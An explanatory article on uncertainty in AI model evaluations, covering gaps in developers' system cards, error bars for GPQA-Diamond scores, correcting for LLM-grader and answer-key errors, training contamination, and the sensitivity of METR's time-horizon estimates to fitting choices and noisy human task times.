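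A missing test also doesn't make a result false. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the 16% does not imply that all the reported differences are noise, only that many comparisons lack the analysis that strong claims need. If one AI model scores 90% and another 40% on a thousand questions, it is clear which did better without a statistical test, but a two-point gap on a small benchmark needs one.

One of Anthropic's tests for Claude Opus 4, a private test about biological weapons, had only 33 questions, so a single answer changes the score by about three percentage points. Anthropic stated the number of questions, which at least lets readers work out a rough confidence interval for themselves.

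Such an interval treats the questions as a random sample from a larger set, which is seldom true. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their questions. Another 12.3% consisted entirely of material that was easy to obtain, and 27.0% included some of it. The results can overstate a model's ability. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators will have numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score on it doesn't show that an AI model can handle awkward ones.

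### From a score to a risk

The remaining source of uncertainty, structure, covers the reasoning that connects a test to a conclusion. The first link is whether the questions measure the ability they are supposed to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, means different things to different people. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured the right thing. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

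Reuel and colleagues found even less documentation. They looked for 28 pieces of information about each benchmark, including its goals, intended uses and known limitations, and the median benchmark had about three. But they had matching descriptive records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and the information about the others may well exist outside their database.

None of the three model reports included an example question from a chemical or biological benchmark. Without one, readers of Anthropic's report could not tell whether the 33 questions about biological weapons tested factual knowledge or planning, or how hard they were. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers print one question and remove the dangerous parts, such as the name of the pathogen. This would reveal much less than publishing the whole test.

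The second link is between the ability and the risk. None of the three developers gave a concrete falsification condition, the STREAM standard's term for evidence that would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic came closest, with thresholds for individual tests, but it did not say how the results would combine, so readers cannot tell whether a model that exceeds two thresholds out of five would count as dangerous. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally.

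Reed and colleagues ask developers to publish, beforehand, an indicative list of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk. They accept the objection that the science is too young for a fixed rule and that experts should weigh all the evidence together, so a developer would be free to depart from the list. Without such a list, a developer can explain away each worrying result as it comes in, perhaps without noticing, and outsiders cannot tell this apart from careful judgement.

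The reports that Staufer and colleagues read also included little of the reasoning behind the tests. Eighteen of the 20 discussed limitations, but only eight did so thoroughly. Only 12 mentioned their assumptions, none thoroughly. Some discussed limitations without covering those of the test method. One OpenAI system card covered limits on what staff could test, such as classified information, but no substantial limits of the procedures.

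Only seven of the 20 reports specified the testers' resources, such as time, computing power and level of access to the AI model. This affects completeness uncertainty because testers with three days and a restricted version of the AI model will miss things that others would find in three months. Just three reports disclosed how the organisation selected the people involved, what it paid them or whether they had conflicts of interest. Even those mostly described the people who provided human baselines rather than the evaluators.

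None of the reports stated when its conclusions would expire. If a developer fine-tunes a model after the test or connects it to new tools, the result may no longer apply. Nuclear plant owners have the same problem when they modify a reactor, because the risk analysis describes the plant before the change.

### Model reports in 2026

Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, and some documents from 2026 contain the information that was scarce in the earlier surveys. METR (2026) contributed a summary to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. The summary states that METR worked under an unpaid agreement, had access through an API (a connection for sending requests to the model), and made its observations as of 23 September. It also identifies the model snapshot that METR tested. It states that METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic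 could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

METR also states the main evidence for its conclusion that Mythos 5.2 is a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable results: one programming task and information that Anthropic provided in a questionnaire and an interview. METR used words rather than numbers to express its doubt that the model could fully automate AI research: "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely".

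Developers' announcements include less information about uncertainty. The table of scores in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the AI model at 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, and 89.3% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, with no uncertainty interval for either score. This hardly matters for the Remote Labor Index, because the next-best AI model in the table scored 21.3%. On OSWorld the next-best scored 87.2%, so readers would need to know the uncertainty to tell whether Fable 5.2 is really better.

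The same page does state that Anthropic's AI models were tested with their safeguards on unless otherwise noted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying AI model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Results with safeguards on are useful to someone choosing a product, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that they can be too reassuring as evidence about danger, because a user may find a way around the safeguards.

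It is still unclear what evidence would have changed Anthropic's conclusion about biological risk. In the exercise for Mythos 5.2, teams wrote reports with the model's help, and graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model was below Anthropic's higher threshold but wanted to know what kind of higher number would have put it above. He described the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes", although he thought this usually led to good decisions.

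OpenAI has been more explicit about one of its thresholds. Before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI published an update that set out two conditions for "Critical" cybersecurity capability, either of which is enough. In the system card, OpenAI (2026) reported that Astra was its first model to reach that level. Outsiders can debate a published definition, but they still need to know which test results would meet it.

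Other claims about Astra are harder to check. In its safety overview, OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol and refers readers to the system card for more information. A statistician would take "significantly" to mean that the difference is larger than chance would easily explain, while most other people would take it to mean "much". OpenAI gives no number alongside the claim to show which meaning it intended.

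Both companies now record changes to their system cards after publication. OpenAI added a note to the Astra card saying that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, from "max effort" to "high effort". An evaluator who assumed that the highest setting always gives the best performance would have underestimated Fable 5 on this test.

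## A benchmark score: what its error bar covers

An evaluator who puts an error bar on a test score has to decide what the bar covers. GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question multiple-choice science test, is a good example because many researchers have studied its weaknesses. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes its questions as the hardest part of a set of 448, which specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. Skilled non-experts got 34% of the full set right, even though they spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. The Diamond questions are those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

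The best AI models now score close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Vals AI, an evaluation company, no longer runs the test on new models because it considers the test saturated.

Suppose a weaker AI model takes the whole test five times and gets 80% of its 990 answers right. How far off could the 80% be?

### These questions, or all similar questions

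*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that the 80% could describe. Benchmark accuracy is how well the AI model does on these 198 questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper as report AI 800-3. It applies the distinction to 22 AI models and three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond.

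The two kinds of accuracy need different error bars. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variation in an AI model's results into two parts. One is the variance between questions, B, which is large if the AI model nearly always gets some questions right and nearly always gets others wrong. The other is the variance within questions, W, which is large if it often gives a right answer on one attempt and a wrong answer to the same question on the next. With N questions and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

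for these questions: W / (N × K)

for all similar questions: B / N + W / (N × K)

B appears only in the second formula. In the first, the questions stay the same, so differences in their difficulty don't add to the error, but another set of 198 questions might be easier or harder.

In the example, let B be 0.12 and W be 0.04. (For right-or-wrong answers the two add up to the accuracy times one minus the accuracy, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.) The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

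these questions: 1.96 × √(0.04 / 990) = 0.012, or ±1.2 points

all similar questions: 1.96 × √(0.12 / 198 + 0.04 / 990) = 0.050, or ±5.0 points

The second interval is four times as wide as the first, with the same AI model, the same answers and the same score. More runs hardly narrow it:

| Runs per question | These 198 questions | All similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.8 points | ±5.6 points |
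| 5 | ±1.2 points | ±5.0 points |
| 20 | ±0.6 points | ±4.9 points |

To halve the ±5.0, an evaluator would need about 800 questions.

Evaluators can report an error bar that is too wide or too narrow. A common method is to divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that this interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The more dangerous mistake is to run the test several times, measure how much the total score varies, and present this as the uncertainty in the AI model's ability. An evaluator who did this in the example would report ±1.2 points instead of ±5.0. Wang criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, for using only this kind of variation.

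Two tests with the same average score can also differ in how much of each kind of variance they have. NIST gives the example of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, on which a group of AI models averaged about 83%. One has questions about small tables of data, and the other has questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Results varied more between questions on the table task, and more between attempts at the same question on the argument task. Repeated runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty more on the argument task, while new questions would reduce it more on the table task.

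Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the particular questions matter. Wang's examples are a driving theory test with published questions and important open problems in mathematics. Someone who claims an AI model is good at science is talking about generalized accuracy and needs the wider interval.

The 198 questions passed a filter and weren't a random sample from all of science, so even the wider interval of ±5.0 covers only other questions that similar specialists might write and that would pass the same filter. It doesn't cover how well the score predicts performance in laboratory work. The formula also treats the questions as independent. If ten of them concern the same reaction, an AI model that misunderstands it may get all ten wrong, much as one bad spring affected every meadow in the German insect study.

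### Comparing two AI models

Suppose a second AI model scores 84%, with similar variances. On these 198 questions, the 4-point gap is uncertain by about ±2 points, so the second model is clearly better on this test. For all similar questions, combining the two models' separate error bars gives about ±7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. NIST found pairs of real AI models with clearly different benchmark accuracy but no clear difference in generalized accuracy.

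The ±7 is unnecessarily wide, however. Both AI models took the same test, so if the questions happened to be easy, both benefited. Wang recommends comparing the AI models question by question, which removes this shared luck:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

Here A and B are the two models' results, and the covariance, Cov, measures how much the models tend to succeed on the same questions. If their success rates across questions have a correlation of 0.8, the uncertainty in the gap falls to about ±3.5 points, and chance again does not easily explain a 4-point gap.

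The improvement can be larger. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two AI models need to differ by 11 points to be distinguished using separate error bars. With question-by-question comparison and many runs, 2 to 4 points are enough. Readers can't make this comparison from a leaderboard that prints one error bar per AI model, because the covariance is different for every pair. Developers would have to publish results for each question.

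### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues also recommend a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the probability p that AI model i answers question j correctly depends on the AI model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aᵢ − dⱼ, where dⱼ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

An AI model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, 50% for one with a difficulty of 2, and 12% for one with a difficulty of 4. The statistical model is "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed numbers to estimate, one for each AI model of interest, and difficulties as random draws. Because the difficulties are random draws, the 198 questions also provide information about questions that could have been written but weren't.

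Testers in other fields have long used such models. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes their use in defence testing, where a system may perform better on some days than others and the army wants to know how it will perform beyond the few days of the trial. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) applies a mixed-effects model to AI models' yes-or-no answers about 200 research papers. It treats the papers, some of which are harder to interpret than others, as the random draws.

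In NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to methods based on simple averages, but with narrower intervals. Mixed models also estimate how difficult each question is. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 AI models. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models, so those ratings are a poor predictor of which questions an AI model can answer.

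The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve and that a question hard for one AI model is hard for all of them. An AI model excellent at physics and poor at chemistry breaks the second assumption. The bell curve may also fit badly for AI models that score 95%, if they get nearly every question right every time and a handful wrong every time. NIST points out that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, which isn't possible if they never state a statistical model.

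With 198 questions, simple averages are usually good enough, because Wang's formulas work well for tests with more than about 100 questions. Many tests of AI agents are much smaller. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute report in *HiBayES* that a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. They designed their software, which uses hierarchical Bayesian models, partly for tests with fewer than 20 results.

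"Hierarchical" means that the model groups results in levels, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subjects, and uses results from the whole benchmark to inform its estimate for each group. If an agent solves three of four chemistry tasks but only 40% of tasks overall, the model estimates the agent's chemistry success rate at somewhere between 40% and 75%, closer to 40% if the subjects tend to resemble one another. This keeps the evaluator from reading too much into four tasks, but it can hide a real exception, such as a dangerous ability the evaluator is looking for.

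In a Bayesian analysis, the evaluator states in advance how plausible each possible accuracy is, then updates this distribution with the data. The updated distribution gives a probability for each possible accuracy, which is useful near a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a rule that treats an AI model as worrying once it gets 25% correct. Treating 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous would be strange. With a Bayesian model, the evaluator can report, say, a 48% chance that the true accuracy is above the threshold. However, someone has to choose the starting distribution, and with very few results this choice can noticeably affect the answer.

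### Errors in the grading

All these methods put an interval around a parameter, the average score. They assume there are no errors in the response, which is the record of whether each answer was right. On GPQA-Diamond, evaluators usually extract the chosen letter with a text-matching rule, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. Free-text answers often need a second language model to grade them, and graders make mistakes.

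Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect blood test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the grader's sensitivity, the share of right answers it marks as right, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong. The observed score contains right answers that the grader recognised and wrong answers that it let through:

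observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true accuracy gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the AI model had answered in free text and scored 80% from a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, its true accuracy would be about 82% (0.70 / 0.85). The grader would have rejected right answers worth 4.1 points and accepted wrong answers worth 1.8 points.

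The same grader scores a weak AI model too high. If the model's true accuracy is 20%, most of its answers are wrong, and the grader marks enough of them correct to raise the score to 27%. With these error rates, the grader overstates any accuracy below 67% and understates any above it, so the gap between a weak AI model and a strong one looks smaller than it is.

The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because someone has to estimate the sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) from a sample of answers that people have also graded. Lee and colleagues include this in the variance of the corrected accuracy θ:

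[V + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

V is the variance of the uncorrected score, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the sample. With 100 of each, the interval for all similar questions widens from ±5.0 to about ±7.3 points. The evaluator would report 82%, with a plausible range of 75% to 90%.

Leaving out the grader's error can be much worse than reporting a wide interval. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. At most levels of true accuracy, the ordinary 95% interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value. Their corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

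The correction is unreliable for a poor grader, though, because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This divisor is 0.85 in the example but close to zero for a grader that is little better than chance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured it on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. For one grader, it was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. At 0.09, a one-point error in the observed score becomes an error of about 11 points in the corrected score.

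The difference between the two AI models also means that evaluators need some human-graded answers from each. Because human grading is expensive, they might prefer to measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for every model, but when Fiedler tried this, one comparison confidently favoured the wrong model. Lee and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the graders they examined was good enough to improve on using the human grades directly.

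### Wrong answer keys

A perfect grader will still mark a right answer wrong if the answer key is mistaken. Answer keys for difficult tests often contain mistakes because few people can check them. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a June 2026 correction that addressed errors in 42% of them.

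GPQA-Diamond is probably much cleaner, since two experts had to answer each question correctly. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a statistical search of 165 of its questions, which flagged 6 (about 4%) as suspicious. On these, weak AI models answered almost at random, while strong ones agreed on the same option, which the key marked as wrong. Either the key is wrong or the question includes a very convincing wrong answer. The statistics can't be used to distinguish the two, and the auditors treated the keys as correct because only specialists could check them. Such searches are still useful for deciding which questions to check. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) reports that up to 84% of the questions its own method flagged turned out to be flawed.

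If 4% of the answers in the key were wrong, and the AI model never chose the same wrong option as the key, a score of 80% would correspond to a true accuracy of 0.80 / 0.96, or 83%. Running the test again would not reveal the error, because the key is the same every time. The error also matters more as AI models improve. For an AI model at 80%, eight wrong answers in the key would account for a fifth of its apparent mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% leaves only about seven mistakes in total, so differences between AI models at that level may reflect errors in the key more than ability in science.

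### Elicitation and answer format

Elicitation usually has little effect on a model's score on a simple test, but it occasionally makes the score meaningless. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open model, on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and levels of randomness. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much, so the settings may have had no effect. Epoch AI also found that most developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores closely matched its independent runs.

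The company that hosts the model made a much bigger difference. Anyone can run an open model and sell access to it, and Epoch AI compared several such providers. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some of them and below 40% with others. Some providers cut answers short or returned nothing. Epoch AI counted errors that persisted after three retries as wrong answers, which it wouldn't normally do in a published score, so the range shows what can happen to a careless evaluator rather than what usually happens.

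*The Metanym Game* (2026) documents a similar failure. The evaluators first limited each answer to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), and Gemini 3.1 Pro often reached the limit before giving its final choice. The software could not read 103 of the 198 answers and counted them as wrong, which gave a score of 82 out of 198, or 41%. The usual formula would give an error bar of about ±7 points. Vals AI measured 95.45% for the preview version of the same model. The evaluators noticed the problem and reran the questions with unreadable answers, but a reader who saw only "41% ± 7" could not have known that unreadable answers had been counted as wrong.

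An evaluator can bring some of this into the error bar by testing several prompts and treating the prompt as another source of variance, as Luettgau and colleagues suggest for testing conditions in general. The ordinary calculation doesn't do this. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes a warning in NIST's draft guidance that a statistical analysis may not account for the format of the prompt. Averaging over prompts isn't enough for a risk claim. Someone trying to misuse an AI model will look for the prompt that works best, and most elicitation failures lower the score, so the error is mostly in one direction and a symmetrical ± describes it poorly.

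The answer format can change what a test measures. Reed and colleagues compared virology scores in two formats and found that o1 and o3 tied in the easier one, while o3 led by nine points in the harder one. Both results are accurate, but they measure different things, so a wider interval should not be used to cover the difference. An evaluator who has only the easier score can at least disclose the format and explain that the score may be close to the test's ceiling.

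Guessing explains part of the difference between formats. If the AI model in the GPQA-Diamond example either works out the answer or picks one of the four options blindly, a score of 80% means that it can work out about 73% of the answers. The score also depends on what counts as being able to answer a question. When researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond repeatedly in 2025, it did no better than guessing under a strict standard of correctness but did better than guessing under looser ones. A user who needs a correct answer every time would care about the strict standard, while someone worried about misuse might care whether the AI model ever answers correctly.

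### Questions seen in training

The text that developers use to train an AI model may include the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* calls this train-test contamination and notes that it inflates scores. If a model has memorised the answers to 10% of the questions, it can score 80% overall by getting only 78% of the others right. If it has memorised 30%, it needs only 71%, and its true score on new questions is below the interval of 75% to 85%.

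Contamination breaks the connection between accuracy on these 198 questions and accuracy on other questions, which is an error in the structure of the analysis. It doesn't bias the benchmark accuracy itself, since the AI model's correct answers are still correct. It can also make the result look more precise, because an AI model that has memorised an answer will tend to give it on every run, which lowers the variance within questions.

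A very high score might be weak evidence that an AI model has memorised a benchmark's answers. According to the website LabIndex, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of GPQA-Diamond questions may be invalid. If all of those had wrong answer keys, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 92%, and one that scored 96% would have to match some of the wrong keys. It might have memorised them, but it might also have made the same errors as the question writers or guessed luckily. Some of the invalid questions may also be ambiguous rather than wrongly keyed.

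A better approach is to test AI models on questions they can't have seen. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme in which outside organisations supply original data that nobody else can access, and NIST tests AI models on it without letting anyone use it for training. The difference between a model's scores on public and secret questions of equal difficulty would directly estimate the effect of contamination. But secrecy makes errors in the answer key harder to find. FutureHouse could check Humanity's Last Exam against the scientific literature only because it had the questions and answers.

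## METR's time horizon: one number with four sources of uncertainty

METR's time horizon expresses an AI model's test results in a familiar unit, the time a person would need for the tasks, whereas a score of 80% on a science test doesn't show how large a job the model can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the time a person needs for a task strongly predicts whether an AI model will succeed at it. The chart of horizons by release date has become one of the most widely shared in AI. METR publishes its code and data, so other researchers can recalculate the horizons and see how much each assumption affects them.

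### From passes and failures to hours

METR's collection of 228 tasks consists of 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from a set called HCAST and five machine-learning research tasks from a set called RE-Bench. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. An AI model usually attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to each AI model's results:

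p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the AI model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β is the steepness of the curve. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as four tasks.

METR also reports an 80% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 makes (t/h)^β equal to 1/4, so

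80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two numbers imply a β of about 0.6. If β were 1, the same 12-hour horizon would come with an 80% horizon of three hours:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success, β = 0.6 | Predicted success, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.9% |
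| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 20% |

Some jobs need an AI model that almost never fails, but METR's data can't support a 99% horizon. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main developers, wrote for METR in January 2026 that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. If mistakes made even 2% of the tasks impossible, no AI model could reach 99%, and every 99% horizon would come out as zero.

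*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% bootstrap interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the collection, so it depends on extending the curve to task lengths nobody has tested the model on. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

### How far each choice moves the number

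In a March 2026 note, METR examined the main sources of uncertainty in its time horizon estimates and refitted the data under other reasonable assumptions. It focused on Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, because the shortage of long tasks makes that model's estimate unusually sensitive to how the data are analyzed.

| What changes | Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Does the interval cover it? |
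|---|---|---|---|
| The sample of tasks | Parameters | Often a factor of two either way | Yes |
| The shape of the curve | Structure | Up to 35% lower for recent AI models | No |
| Leaving out public tasks | Parameters, or structure if the AI model has seen them | From 12 hours to about 7 for Opus 4.6 | Partly |
| Noise in human times | Input | Perhaps 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6 | No |
| Correcting a fitting mistake | Parameters | Up to 20% lower for recent AI models | No |

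METR considers the sample of tasks the most important of these. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the sample from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That narrowed the intervals for the strongest AI models, but 31 tasks still have to represent all long software work. The sample is small because good tasks are expensive. Kwa, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), explained that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

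The shape of the curve matters because AI models occasionally fail at very easy tasks. Suppose an AI model fails 10 of 100 attempts at tasks where the curve predicts 99.9% success. Each failure adds the negative logarithm of its predicted probability to the fitting error, which is 6.9 for a probability of 0.001. If the curve predicted 95% success instead, each failure would add only 3.0. Minimizing the error therefore produces a flatter curve, which also changes the predictions for long tasks, where there is little data to correct them.

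In a demonstration, METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 with every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although a better record should mean a longer horizon. The new curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. For Opus 4.6, the estimated horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. To compare the fits, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted the AI model's results on it from the rest. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI model predicted best, but several others, including the standard curve, did almost as well. The data therefore don't clearly favour one horizon over another.

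The fitting mistake also involved steepness. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalized large values of β. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularization, to keep a model from fitting noise, but this one made all the curves slightly too flat. That lowered the 50% horizons of weak AI models and raised those of strong ones. The bootstrap could not have revealed the mistake, since every round used the same penalty.

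About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, so an AI model might have seen them in training. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5–10% for most AI models, but it lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had always failed.

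METR doubts that contamination explains the drop, although the pattern suggests it. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also does well on other tasks that involve optimising code. METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. If so, 12 hours and 7 hours are both legitimate estimates from slightly different sets of tasks.

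The March note does not deal with errors in the response. Besides checking for cheating, METR has compared automatic scoring with an overall judgement of the work, and reports on its page of current horizons that AI agents do substantially worse under the latter. Code can pass every automatic test and still be too untidy for anyone to use. To claim that an AI model can do a software engineer's work, an evaluator would therefore need to lower the horizon or state that a pass means only that the scoring program accepted the answer.

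### Noise in the human times

METR's curve takes the time people need to complete a task as its input, and scientists in all seven audited fields seldom report uncertainty in inputs. METR estimated the noise in these times from tasks that several people had completed. Averaging four people's times reduces the usual error from a factor of about three to about 1.6. An expert's estimate is usually within a factor of four of the true length.

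HCAST contributor abstractapplic points out that METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of their task and 10 hours for the hard version. At least one of those estimates must be wrong.

Random errors in the recorded times can bias the horizon. Tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length someone overestimated, so an AI model that passes a "24-hour" task may have done less than 24 hours of work. The noise also flattens the curve, just as the botanist's faulty thermometer weakened the apparent effect of temperature. For the strongest AI models, both problems tend to raise the 50% horizon, while the 80% horizon tends to come out too low.

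METR couldn't remove the noise, so it used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". SIMEX adds more noise to the data, measures how much the estimate changes, and uses that change to estimate what the result would be without any noise. In the botanist's case, the true effect was 5 millimetres per degree, but temperature errors with a variance of 1 made it look like 4. If the botanist adds more random errors of the same size, the apparent effect drops to 3.33, a fall of one sixth. Assuming that the original errors also lowered the effect by one sixth gives 4 / (5/6) = 4.8, much closer to the true value. It isn't exactly 5 because the two proportional falls are only approximately equal.

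METR did the same with human times. It created 200 noisier datasets at each of several noise levels, refitted the curve to each, and described the results with the equation

horizon(λ) = horizon(0) × e^(kλ)

The added noise, λ, is measured as a multiple of the noise already in the data, and k is estimated from the simulations. Setting λ to −1 represents data without noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

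The result is very uncertain. Doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Working backwards from those extremes gives the range METR could not rule out, from no reduction to a 60% reduction. SIMEX also needs an estimate of the noise already in the data, and nobody can check the extrapolation against noise-free data.

As a cruder check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. The 50% horizons of recent AI models fell by only 10–15%, and some were still above eight hours. Gross overestimates of how long the longest tasks take therefore can't explain the high horizons on their own. The check doesn't correct errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as taking six hours.

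METR concludes that reasonable alternatives generally keep the horizon inside its interval. That is true of each correction separately, but most of them point downwards, so they add up:

| Curve, after correcting for noise | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Same steepness for every AI model | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Logistic with occasional failures on easy tasks | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
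| Weibull, a curve from survival analysis | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

Two of the four private-only results are slightly below the lower end of the published interval, 5.3 hours (about 5 hours 18 minutes), and the other two are barely above it. This doesn't prove the published interval wrong, because the private tasks alone would have their own interval. But if a safety threshold were set at eight hours, Opus 4.6 would be above it according to the headline figure and below it according to every number in this table.

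Another correction has the opposite effect. METR's averages leave out people who gave up after six hours of work, although their failures suggest that the task takes longer than that. In the November 2026 reanalysis that widened METR's intervals by 14%, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, which could offset much of the reduction from SIMEX.

Kwa agrees about the direction but defends METR's choice, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with a task's length. The best estimate is probably somewhere between ignoring failures and counting all of them. METR also takes the geometric mean of the human times, and an ordinary average would be about 25% higher. Hiring top engineers would lower the times. Neither choice is a mistake, but a figure like "12 hours" depends on whom METR hired and how it averaged their times.

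### Whether equal jumps mean equal progress

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis of 26 AI models. In the simpler of their two statistical models, the probability p that AI model j succeeds at a task of length t is

log(p / (1 − p)) = αⱼ − β × f(log₂ t)

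The AI model's ability is αⱼ, and f converts human time into difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let f be a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as human time rises. If METR's assumption held, f would be a straight line. The fitted curve was nearly straight except for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

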